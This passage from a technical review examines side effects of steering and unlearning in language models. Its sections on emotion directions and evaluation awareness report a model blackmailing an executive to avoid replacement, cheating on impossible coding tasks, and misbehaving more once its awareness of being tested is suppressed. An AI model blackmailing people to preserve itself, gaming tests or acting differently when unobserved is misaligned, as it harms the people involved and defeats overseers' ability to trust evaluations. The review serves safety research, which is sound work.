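Other side effects would be less welcome. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50 points more often, as expected, but it also made the model choose anti-immigration answers 21.6 points more often. A feature specifically about immigration changed those answers by only 3.9 points. The texts that activate a feature are therefore a poor guide to what turning it up will change. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed both effects.

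Some features had effects developers would want. Turning up a feature for considering multiple perspectives, for example, cut the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. The study tested only 29 features out of millions and sampled only ten answers per question, so it can't show how common such features are.

Anthropic also found in preliminary tests that changing the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering. If this holds up, some of the side effects may come from associations the model learned from human writing, where views on abortion and immigration often go together, rather than from steering being imprecise.

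### Weakening emotion concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for 171 emotion words. They had the model write stories about characters with each emotion. They then averaged its activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. Each direction represents the concept of an emotion, whoever it applies to, and the researchers don't claim that the model feels anything.

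Weakening the "loving", "happy" or "calm" direction made the model less sycophantic but harsher. In one test prompt, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. The original model disagreed politely and suggested a way to test the idea. Weakening "loving" made it disagree more bluntly. Greatly weakening "calm" made it swear at the user, say they were having a mental breakdown and tell them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

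The same trade-off may occur in ordinary training. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging or moralising. This is only suggestive, because the models differ in many other ways.

Emotion directions also affected more serious misconduct. In one scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues measured how often the model blackmailed him after they added or subtracted an emotion direction at 5% of the activation's typical length.

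| Change | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

Interventions of equal strength had opposite effects, so interference alone can't explain the results. The model's rate of cheating on impossible programming tasks also rose with the strength of the "desperate" direction, from about 5% when the direction was strongly suppressed to about 70% when it was strongly amplified. Suppressing "desperate" therefore seems to have improved the model's conduct on both tests.

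When the researchers subtracted twice as much "calm", the model often revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it for blackmail. This doesn't count as blackmail, so the measured blackmail rate could fall at higher strengths while the behaviour got worse.

### Does a model need something like gut feelings?

According to the somatic marker hypothesis, people need emotional signals to make good decisions. None of these studies tests whether this is also true of models. A direct test would be to delete a broad set of emotion directions and give the model a task such as the Iowa Gambling Task. Researchers would also need to check that the model could still identify the good decks, and compare the result with that of deleting random directions of similar size.

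The closest evidence comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that the model blackmailed more often when they weakened its "nervous" direction. It also reasoned confidently and with few moral reservations, whereas the original model usually showed some concern about the ethics even when it went ahead. The hypothesis would predict this if nervousness works as a warning signal. The result also resembles the behavior of the patients with vmPFC damage who approved of harmful acts in hard moral dilemmas.

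Another experiment suggests that emotion directions can make options more or less attractive to the model. The model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers added a direction while it read some of the options. Adding "blissful" raised an option's rating by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess. The option would then win about 77% of the time against one that had been equally popular. Adding "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points, so the option would win only about 15% of the time.

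But the hypothesis is that losing emotional signals makes decisions worse in general, and here the effect depended on the emotion. Weakening "desperate" stopped the blackmail, while weakening "calm" or "nervous" increased it. The blackmail test also measures conduct, and a model that judges uncertain outcomes well could still blackmail someone. The experiments show that emotion directions affect what a model chooses, but they leave open whether a model without them would choose badly.

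### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail scenario, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Developers worry that a model may behave well only because it knows it is being tested. Suppressing the capability to recognise tests is a way to check whether a model has a disposition to behave differently during them.

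*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on this research, reports that Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned responses in one evaluation rose from 0% to 8% after researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua says the effect occurs only sometimes.

Anthropic ran a better-controlled test for its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, using an early version of the model:

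1. The researchers built three directions from pairs of similar prompts. One contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, another contrasted monitored and unmonitored outputs, and the last contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that don't.
2. As a control, they built directions from pairs with no relevant meaning, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.
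3. They subtracted each direction at every layer, at about the highest strength that didn't produce strange outputs.
4. They ran automated audits, in which other models try to provoke misconduct and score the results.

When the model's awareness of being tested was suppressed, its outputs mentioned testing less often and its misconduct rose moderately. The largest increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse it, with smaller increases in obeying harmful instructions from an operator and in deceiving users. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. Even with this suppression, the model misbehaved less than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

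It is unclear whether the extra misconduct is a side effect. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses two explanations for a similar result in that model. The model may cooperate with misuse more often in ordinary use, and have behaved better in testing because it noticed the test. In that case, the suppression revealed an existing disposition. Alternatively, wondering "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises a suspicious request. Suppressing that thought would then make the model more gullible, which would be collateral damage.

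The pattern in Mythos Preview slightly favours the second explanation, that the directions carry a more general suspicion. A model that was hiding bad intentions should also have sought power or protected itself more once it stopped noticing the test, but the main increase was in cooperation with misuse, which suspicion does most to prevent. Researchers could check this by suppressing the same directions on real user requests, which the model has no reason to treat as tests. If it still cooperated with misuse more often, the second explanation is probably right.

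### From suppression at run time to permanent removal

Some of these results should carry over to permanent edits. DIM's deletion can also be done by editing the weights, so its side effects should be nearly identical in an edited model. If a method adds the same vector to every token, as PCA does, a developer could make it permanent by adding a constant to one layer. Methods that act only on certain prompts are harder to make permanent, and so is CAA, which changes only the tokens after the user's message.

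The results are a much weaker guide to removal by further training, which can change the model in many ways besides moving it along one direction. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on flawed data that encouraged traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. They used persona vectors to compare suppressing these traits at run time with preventing them during training. Subtracting a trait's vector while the fine-tuned model ran weakened the trait but also lowered MMLU scores.

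Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards preserved more of the model's general ability. When the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. The method prevents a trait from forming, so its success isn't evidence that a developer could remove an existing trait without side effects.

A permanent removal also applies in every situation. Someone running a model as a programming agent could turn down "desperate" for that job alone and restore it when the model talks with people in distress. If the developer had removed it from the weights, the change would affect those conversations too, and nobody has tested whether a model with less "desperate" is worse at them.

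## Why removal spreads

Unlearning and steering both have unintended effects on a model. The usual explanation is entanglement, meaning that the targeted capability or disposition shares representations or parameters with other abilities.

### Overlapping directions

Under superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, each as a direction. Some of these directions must overlap, because an n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical.

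*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five directions in a plane, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so they overlap by 0.31. If a text contains two neighbouring concepts at strength 1, measuring either of them gives 1.31 instead of 1. A model can tolerate such errors if only a few concepts are active at once.

Deletion is harder to tolerate. If r is the deleted direction and t is another with an overlap of 0.3, then

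t' = t − 0.3r

‖t'‖² = 1 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3² = 0.91

The deletion therefore removes 9% of t's squared length. In general, the fraction removed is the square of the overlap, so it is 1% for an overlap of 0.1 and 64% for an overlap of 0.8.

The change is larger in texts that also contain the target. Suppose a text contains t at strength 1 and the target r at strength 5. Its component along t is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 before the deletion and 0.91 afterwards. Losing the extra 1.5 may help the model if it was only interference, or hurt it if later layers relied on it.

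Lack of room forces surprisingly little overlap. According to a bound that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review, if d directions share n dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap of

√((d − n) / (n(d − 1)))

or more, ignoring its sign. For a million directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, this is about 0.016. If all the overlaps were that small, deleting one direction would cost each of the others about 0.02% of its squared length. Crowding alone is therefore a poor explanation for large side effects on particular topics.

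Larger overlaps probably arise because related concepts have similar representations. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this structural interference, to distinguish it from incidental interference, which comes from a shortage of dimensions. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) measured it in Gemma 3, using directions for 28 scales of meaning, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, in the vectors that the model first assigns to words. Many pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, but many others had overlaps of 0.1 to 0.3. Two directions tended to overlap more when people's ratings of words on those two scales were more closely correlated in a survey (r = 0.76).

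They then moved a word along one direction and asked the model to judge it on another scale. For example, making "winter" more beautiful also made the model more likely to call it kind. These side effects grew in proportion to the overlap between the two directions. They averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, which had a billion parameters, and were smaller in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models. The researchers had chosen a strength that kept the output coherent, so the model's judgments changed without an obvious breakdown.

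Using a mathematical transformation to reduce the overlaps also made the directions match human ratings about 20% less well. Some of the overlap therefore probably encodes information about the words, and removing it would lose that information.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that small artificial networks definitely exhibit superposition, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that it remains a hypothesis for large language models. The case for entanglement doesn't depend on superposition, because related concepts could overlap even in a model with enough dimensions to represent them separately.

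### How overlap becomes damage

Dolgova and Stich calculated the damage in a case simple enough to solve. A linear regression predicts a number by taking the dot product of an example's features with a set of weights. Suppose someone trains it on n examples and then tries to make it forget one of them, x_f, by gradient ascent. Each step has two effects:

1. The error on x_f grows by a factor of 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², where η is the step size.
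2. The error on any other example x_q changes by 2η(x_q·x_f) times the current error on x_f.

The second effect is zero if the two examples are perpendicular. After T steps, the expected squared error on a retained example exceeds that of a retrained model by about

(x_q·x_f)² × c × σ²

where c = [((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1) / ‖x_f‖²]² and σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. The overlap changes the prediction in proportion, and squaring the error squares the overlap. An example with an inner product of 0.8 therefore suffers 16 times the harm of one with 0.2, since 0.64 ÷ 0.04 = 16.

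For instance, if x_f has length 1 and η is 0.05, ten steps add 1.63σ² to the squared error at an overlap of 0.8 and 0.10σ² at 0.2. Twenty steps add 21.0σ² and 1.31σ². Doubling the number of steps multiplies the damage by about 13 in both cases, so the ratio between them stays the same.

The result assumes a linear true relationship, features that follow a bell curve, independent noise, and more examples than features. It covers the deletion of a single example with no training on retained data, and it leaves out a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It also treats the features as fixed, whereas unlearning in a neural network changes them. The exact square is therefore unlikely to hold in a language model, but damage should still concentrate on whatever the model represents similarly to the target.

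Training on retained data may not fully repair the damage. Dolgova and Stich analysed this repair for a different method, which gives the forget examples random yes-or-no labels. In their idealised case, training on all the retained examples restores the model's agreement with a retrained model on those examples, but not necessarily on new ones.

A small linear model shows why. It gives each example a score, where 0 means a 50% chance of "yes" and higher scores mean a greater chance. The retained example is (1, 0), with a score of 2, and the forget example is (0.6, 0.8). A model retrained on the retained example alone has the weights (2, 0). Random labels push the score on the forget example towards 0, and the weights that give this score while keeping the retained example at 2 are (2, −1.5).

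| Case | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Retained example (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Forget example (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| New case (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The retained example's second entry is zero, so the error in the second weight doesn't affect its output. The new case has a nonzero second entry, and its chance of "yes" falls from 83% to 67%. Adding more retained examples helps only if they cover the directions in which new cases resemble the forget set. The analysis assumes that training runs until it converges and that there are at least as many features as examples, which leaves some directions uncovered.

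Besides handwritten digits, Dolgova and Stich tested photographs from 100 categories. They made a network forget half of its training photos of couches, then compared its accuracy with that of a retrained network.

| Photographs | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new photos | 72.1% | 69.6% | 67.9% |
| Couch photos it should have kept | 99.7% | 66.6% | 88.2% |
| New couch photos | 49.6% | 31.0% | 50.2% |

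Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points on new photos overall, but by 33 points on retained photos of couches and 19 on new ones. This fits the theory well. The results for random labels fit it less well, because accuracy was about right on new couches but too low on retained ones. However, when the researchers grouped photos by similarity to the forget set instead of by category, predictions deviated most from the retrained network's on the most similar photos, both retained and new.

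*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from language models. After facts about public figures were removed from Llama 3 8B, performance fell more on retained examples whose activations were closer to those of the forget set. With NPO, the model's score on neighbouring facts fell from 87.6 to 72.1, while its MMLU score fell from 63.3% to 62.8%.

### Separating biology from everything else

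These results show that damage is greatest where overlap is greatest, but things that overlap also tend to be alike in other ways, such as vocabulary. A better test would vary the overlap while keeping the texts and the unlearning method the same. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*.

Six models with 254 million parameters each were trained on English Wikipedia, using the method that Shilov and colleagues developed for removing biology. In each layer, the method reserves for biology one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. Biology articles update only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, the method switches the reserved parts off, so the model learns to work without them. The remaining articles train the whole model.

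The six models were trained with this method for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training, and with ordinary training before that. By three measures, the longer a model was trained with the method, the further its activations for biology were from its activations for other subjects. This separation grew most between the 40% and 60% models, so the six fell into two groups more than along an even scale.

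The researchers then unlearned biology from every model in three ways. The first combined a form of gradient ascent with training on retained text. The second, weight divergence regularization, trained on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third was RMU. The researchers compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, the point where loss on biology had risen by 0.4 (about 49% higher perplexity).

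| Method | Damage to retained text in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated ones | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | About 4 times | Clear gap between the two groups |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times | Margins of error overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times | Very little damage in any model, and the 20% model did as well as the separated ones |

Gradient ascent also did about four times as much damage to performance on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment in the most entangled model, even though none of the methods trained on those subjects during unlearning. RMU showed no clear pattern on these articles.

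The texts and unlearning methods were the same throughout, so something about the models must have caused the difference. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation across topics. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. It confined much of the biology knowledge to a few weights, and knowledge stored that way may be easier to remove whether or not its activations overlap with those of other knowledge. The separated models may also have learned biology less thoroughly, which could make that knowledge easier to disrupt.

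*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that ordinary unlearning worked better after the representations of forget and retain data were separated in an already trained model. The separation step was not designed to make the model forget anything. Reserved weights can't explain that result, so overlap between representations probably causes some collateral damage. How much it causes in a large commercial model is unknown.

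### Dogs, castles and image generators

Overlap and damage are also related in text-to-image models. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tested 13 ways of making Stable Diffusion unable to draw a chosen kind of object. They estimated overlap as the share of the target's activations that lay close to those of a related concept. The table shows results for STEREO, one of the most aggressive methods. The last column shows how well the model still draws related things, such as donkeys after losing the ability to draw horses, on a scale where the original model scores 100.

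| Forgotten concept | Overlap | Related concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 |

The damage follows the expected order but isn't proportional to the overlap. Going from castle to cat adds 0.50 to the overlap and lowers the score by only 4 points, while going from cat to dog adds 0.12 and lowers it by 26. This may be partly because STEREO erased cats less completely than the other concepts. With five more objects and four methods, greater overlap again tended to go with more damage, though the average score only fell from 65.0 to 58.8.

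Wang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the damage:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here κ is the overlap, ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, and L limits how quickly the output can change as activations move. γ is the average distance that the removal moves activations for other concepts. If κ is above zero, complete erasure (ε = 0) must move some of those activations.

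The limit is weaker than it looks. κ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy, whereas γ is an average over prompts about all the other concepts. If donkeys shared most of the horse region but a thousand other concepts shared none of it, the average would barely change. The proof therefore has to assume that the overlap carries over to an equal share of those prompts. The researchers also measured κ at only one layer, and information elsewhere in the network might make it possible to edit horses without affecting donkeys. Even when an edit moves an activation, it doesn't always spoil the picture.

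Comparing methods suggests that much of the damage is avoidable. RECE scored 56.1 on preserving related concepts, while STEREO scored only 18.0. Their erasure scores were almost the same (99.4 for RECE and 99.8 for STEREO), and RECE had slightly fewer leaks through indirect prompts. Both methods were tested on the same overlapping concepts, so the gap in preservation must come from how each one erases them. Still, none of the 13 methods scored both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on preservation, averaged over the five targets.

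### Shared parts, blunt updates and strange activations

Some damage may occur because different facts depend on the same piece of knowledge. In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a model trained to forget that Paris is the capital of France also forgot that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. One way to make "Paris" less likely is to damage the model's understanding of "capital", which would affect both facts.

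Two details support this reading. The training did not suppress the false statement that Paris is the capital of Italy, so the model wasn't just avoiding the word "Paris". The effect was also very weak in languages with other alphabets, which suggests the damage was mostly to the English word "capital" or how the model interprets it in that sentence. This is one example from an informal report, so the 75% may not be typical.

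A second explanation is that unlearning updates target more text than necessary. In the sentence "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie", only the last word gives the fact, but gradient ascent and NPO make the whole sentence less likely. This would explain why Scholten and colleagues found damage to ordinary words in unrelated text.

Blunt updates are a weaker explanation for damage to neighbouring facts. Xu and colleagues found that unlearning changed predictions much more at the words that carry the fact than at ordinary words. They also tried to improve an existing reinforcement learning method for unlearning, using two training algorithms. Focusing the training signal on words that carry facts improved forgetting but didn't consistently help neighbouring facts, where the score rose from 61.4 to 63.9 with one algorithm and fell from 71.9 to 70.4 with the other. Training more often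 on retained examples close to the forget set raised that score by about six points with both algorithms.

If imprecise updates had caused most of the damage to neighbouring facts, the first change should have helped more. But this method starts from a model trained to refuse questions about the target, so the model may still know some of the "lost" facts but refuse to give them.

The third possibility is that the intervention pushes activations outside their usual range, as ablation can. Shi and colleagues describe how Cassano and colleagues tested this on methods that erase concepts from image generators by turning features down. At a typical strength, 45–100% of the altered activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the method. Visible defects appeared in 43–61% of the pictures, compared with 1–2% of those from the unaltered generators.

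Cassano and colleagues then used the same features only for locating the concept in a picture, and replaced the parts that contained it. For one method, this cut the share of pictures with defects from 57% to 16%. The features had located the concept well enough, so most of the damage in that case came from how the method had used them.

These explanations are compatible, but each fits some kinds of damage better than others. Shared knowledge best explains the loss of neighbouring facts, and blunt updates can explain small losses across unrelated text. Activations outside their usual range are a likely cause of gibberish, which an RMU model, for example, can produce after a hazardous word appears in the prompt.

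### What could change a disposition and spare a capability

None of these explanations was designed for cases like Fafuła's, where two models became more optimistic about shares after losing refusal but followed instructions about as well as before. Activations far outside their usual range are an unlikely cause, because they should have disrupted the models' answers, yet every answer was in the required format. Blunt updates might explain why the models used fewer words of uncertainty, if the developer had trained them against refusals full of such words, but wouldn't obviously explain why the models bet on a rise more often.

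Overlapping directions are a better candidate, because a small shift can reverse a close decision without changing an easy one. Suppose a removal lowers the score of one answer relative to another by 0.5, on the scale used in the random-label example. A model that gave the two answers equal probability now chooses the other answer 62% of the time. A model that gave the correct answer to an exam question a probability of 95% still gives it 92%, so a test that counts only the model's top choice records no change. Dispositions appear mostly in close decisions, so they can change while scores on knowledge tests stay the same.

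Kozlowski and colleagues' results offer another reason to expect this. Three dimensions captured 40–55% of the variation in how the model's words scored on the 28 scales, and the most important one ran roughly from bad to good. If caution, optimism and warmth also share a few dimensions, it would be hard to remove one without changing the others. But the scales describe what words mean, and nobody has shown that a model's own tendencies are arranged this way.

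*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* suggests that tendencies are harder to separate from general capabilities than facts are. If so, removing a disposition should usually damage capabilities too. The reasoning models that did worse on hard problems after refusal was removed fit this prediction, but the nearly unchanged MMLU scores of other models are evidence against it.

A slight push on close decisions also can't fully explain Fafuła's result. His models nearly always repeated the same bet, so few of their bets seem to have been close, unless the sampling settings made them look more settled than they were. Shifting 7 to 12% of the bets probably took a larger change, perhaps in how the models weighed good and bad news before choosing.

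Researchers could test the overlap explanation by finding a direction for optimism in the original models and measuring its overlap with the refusal direction. They could then delete only the part of the refusal direction that is perpendicular to the optimism direction. If the models stopped refusing but bet as they had originally, overlap would be the likely cause of the shift in betting. If they still bet more on a rise, something else probably caused it.

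## Predicting the damage before the removal

Researchers usually discover side effects by testing a model they have already changed. To predict the damage, they must estimate what will get worse, and by how much, before they change the model. Their prediction should also be more accurate than simple guesses, such as that everything will get equally worse, or that whatever usually gets worse will do so again.

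R² measures how much better a forecast is than guessing the average for everything:

R² = 1 − (total squared error of the forecast) ÷ (total squared error of guessing the average)

Suppose a removal lowers accuracy in three subjects by 2, 5 and 8 points. Guessing the mean, 5, each time gives squared errors of 9, 0 and 9, a total of 18. A forecast of 3, 5 and 7 has a total of 2, so R² is 1 − 2/18 ≈ 0.89. A forecast of 5, 8 and 11 has a total of 27, so R² is −0.5, even though it puts the subjects in the right order. Rank correlation depends only on the order, so it is 1, the maximum, for both forecasts.

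### Forecasting damage from unlearning

Su and colleagues tried to predict ρ, the rise in loss on other text relative to the rise on the forget set. They trained regressions on 80 features of the forget set and the test text, none of which come from inside the model that will be changed. Some features describe one text, such as its length, its vocabulary and how similar its passages are to each other. Others compare the two, such as the distance between their average embeddings (vectors that represent a text's content, computed here by a small separate model).

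They tried ridge regression, which adds up weighted features, and two regression methods that combine many decision trees. They trained on nine of the ten subject areas, leaving each out in turn as a test, and held out the tenth entirely. The table gives R² for each model and unlearning method.

| Model and method | Left-out areas, best regression | Held-out area, best regression | Held-out area, regression chosen beforehand |
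|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NPO | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The last column best reflects real use because it uses whichever regression did best on the left-out areas. The middle column picks the best regression after the results are known, which a developer can't do. The difference matters most for gradient ascent on Qwen, where both tree methods scored 0.87 on the left-out areas but only 0.50 and 0.26 on the held-out area. Even the lower figures are well above zero. For gradient ascent on Llama, an R² of 0.57 means the predictions missed ρ by 0.07 on average. But the final test covers a single subject area, so the differences between rows may be partly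 due to chance.

The distance between the two texts' average embeddings was the strongest feature by far, and the regression predicted less damage when the distance was greater. Forget sets with longer documents, or with more passages that closely resembled each other, tended to cause more damage. The smaller coefficients are hard to interpret because many features measure almost the same thing. For example, more variation in document length raised the predicted damage when length was counted in characters but lowered it when length was counted in words.

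A control on Llama used only features of the average embeddings. Its rank correlation with the actual damage was 0.43 for gradient ascent, compared with 0.54 for the full set of features. For NPO the figures were 0.35 and 0.56, and for UNDIAL they were about equal, at 0.60 and 0.59. Simple distance therefore accounts for much of the forecaster's performance. Su and colleagues also report much higher correlations for the same kind of test, up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL, which are hard to reconcile with these. The forecaster's ability to rank risks is therefore less certain than the table suggests.

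The forecaster also needs many finished unlearning runs to learn from, in this case 90 for each combination of model and method. That could be worthwhile for a company that handles a steady stream of deletion requests, but not for a developer who only wants to remove one hazardous subject.

### Forecasting the side effects of steering

Ong and colleagues built a forecaster that learns only from the original model. They studied 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and strictness in refusing, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. To measure the actual side effects, they steered each model along 47 to 52 directions and had another language model score about 128,000 responses per model on all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the direction-behaviour pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. Most of the variation followed one pattern, in which responses became either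 more elaborate or more terse.

The forecaster uses none of those steered responses. It works as follows:

1. Collect 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary responses from the model, with a score for each behaviour.
2. Record the activations at the layer where the steering would happen, and at another layer four or five further on.
3. For each behaviour j, fit a direction rⱼ that predicts its score from the later activations.
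4. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
5. Predict the effect on behaviour j of steering along vᵢ, the direction for behaviour i, as (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ.

The matrix estimates what the added direction becomes by the later layer, and the dot product measures how much the result resembles behaviour j.

The table compares this forecaster with the usual shortcut, the cosine similarity between two steering directions. The rank correlations are for behaviours whose steering effects were not given to the forecaster. The percentages show how often each method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease, counting only the tenth of side effects that the method predicted would be largest.

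| Measure | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Rank correlation, forecaster | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Rank correlation, copying the most similar behaviour already tested | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Right direction, cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Right direction, forecaster | 68% | 78% | 71% |

The forecaster clearly beats always guessing the more common direction of change, which was right 50–58% of the time. It also clearly beats cosine similarity at ranking, but its advantage in predicting the direction of change is only 2 to 4 points, and in a matched comparison the gaps were within the margin of error in all three models. The rank correlations cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the fitted directions could recognise reliably. Across all 67 behaviours, the correlations fell to between 0.22 and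 0.30.

The forecaster is worse at finding the largest side effects. The most extreme tenth of its predictions included only 18–23% of them, though it got the direction of those right at least 90% of the time. A much simpler rule, which flags the behaviours that change most whatever the model is steered towards, did better. When each method flagged five behaviours, 42–54% of the simple rule's choices were among the largest effects, compared with 25–34% of the forecaster's. But the simple rule needs measurements from earlier steering, so it can't be used on a model that nobody has tested.

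### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Earlier studies disagreed about whether overlap with a safety direction predicts the side effects of steering. Ong and colleagues found that it does, but only weakly. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. The best version also varied by model. Plain cosine explained 19% in Qwen but only 1% in Gemma 3 12B, so studies of different models could easily have reached opposite conclusions.

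Similarity, however refined, also can't capture differences between A's effect on B and B's effect on A, because it is the same whichever way it is measured. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. The forecaster can handle such cases because it uses one direction for producing a behaviour and another for recognising it.

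The most practical failure is that similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal in any of the three models. A developer therefore can't assume that a direction almost perpendicular to the refusal direction is safe to use.

This is consistent with the evidence that overlap causes some collateral damage. Overlap at one layer can contribute to a side effect without determining it, because later layers also transform what was added.

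Overlap predicted the damage better in the study of refusal unlearning by Mushtaq and colleagues. Before changing the model, they took 200 prompts for each area and computed one direction for cybersecurity and another for safety at layer 5. They then measured how similar each direction was to the activations for other areas. In Mistral 7B, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety prompts, while the safety direction was similar to those for all the other areas. The lost refusals followed roughly the same pattern, since unlearning refusals on cybersecurity mostly affected safety, and unlearning them on safety affected several areas.

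The match is encouraging, partly because the researchers took the layer from earlier work instead of searching for one that produced a match. But they compared only two targets, reported the overlap for only one model and gave no correlation. In one clear exception, the safety direction also overlapped with toxicity, yet Mistral's refusals on toxicity fell by only 3.5 points. The overlap seems to have predicted which target was riskier to remove, but not everything that would be damaged.

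### Predicting spread between languages

*Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that forgets something in one language also forgets it in others. The researchers translated the TOFU questions about fictional authors into ten languages and trained Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, on them. They then made the model unlearn two of the fictional authors in one language at a time. Developers usually want forgetting to spread between languages, so that a fact deleted in English doesn't survive in French. But the smaller losses on the retain set spread in a similar pattern, so whatever predicts the spread of the intended forgetting may also help predict the spread of these losses.

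Similarity of syntax predicted the spread better than the other two measures tested, which both compare the languages' sounds. But its correlation with the spread was only 0.35 to 0.40, which corresponds to 12–16% of the variation. Korean syntax is further from English than Russian syntax is, yet with one method, unlearning in English cut the probability of the forgotten answers to 24% of its original value in Korean and only to 38% in Russian.

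The spread was also asymmetric, as with steering. Unlearning in Russian reduced the probability in English to 20%, a much larger effect than unlearning in English had on Russian. The distance between two languages can't predict that difference by itself, because it is the same in both directions. General damage was even harder to predict. After unlearning in English, for example, perplexity on ordinary text rose most in Indonesian.

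### Detecting damage without a full set of tests

*REVIVING YOUR MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MNEME, a method that can sometimes serve in place of a forecast, though it needs the changed model and so can't be run before the removal. It trains a small network on the activations of the original and changed models as they process the same 200 million tokens of general text. The network breaks these activations into roughly 100,000 features, each active on a particular kind of text. A feature that weakens after the change may indicate a lost ability. A language model describes each feature and assigns it to a subject, such as chemistry, and the researchers compare the flagged subjects with those in which test scores changed.

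After RMU removed hazardous knowledge from three models, this method identified the affected MMLU subjects with 92–98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random guesses. GPT-4o, which guessed the affected subjects from the topic of the removal alone, also did much worse than this method. However, only GPT-4o's guesses were true forecasts, because they required no access to the changed model.

The results for other kinds of training are less convincing. When Llama 2 7B had been fine-tuned on harmless instructions, MNEME was slightly less accurate at finding signs of lost safety than GPT-4o's guesses (92.9% versus 94.1%). On a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, MNEME found 68.2% of the harmful changes with no false alarms. But its accuracy was also 68.2%, which can only happen if every item in the test was a real change, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

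Kassem and colleagues describe the method as predicting side effects, but "early detection" describes it more accurately. It can't help a developer decide whether to attempt a removal, though it could help them decide what to test before releasing the modified model, particularly if nobody has thought to write a test for the lost ability.

### Lesion maps in neurology

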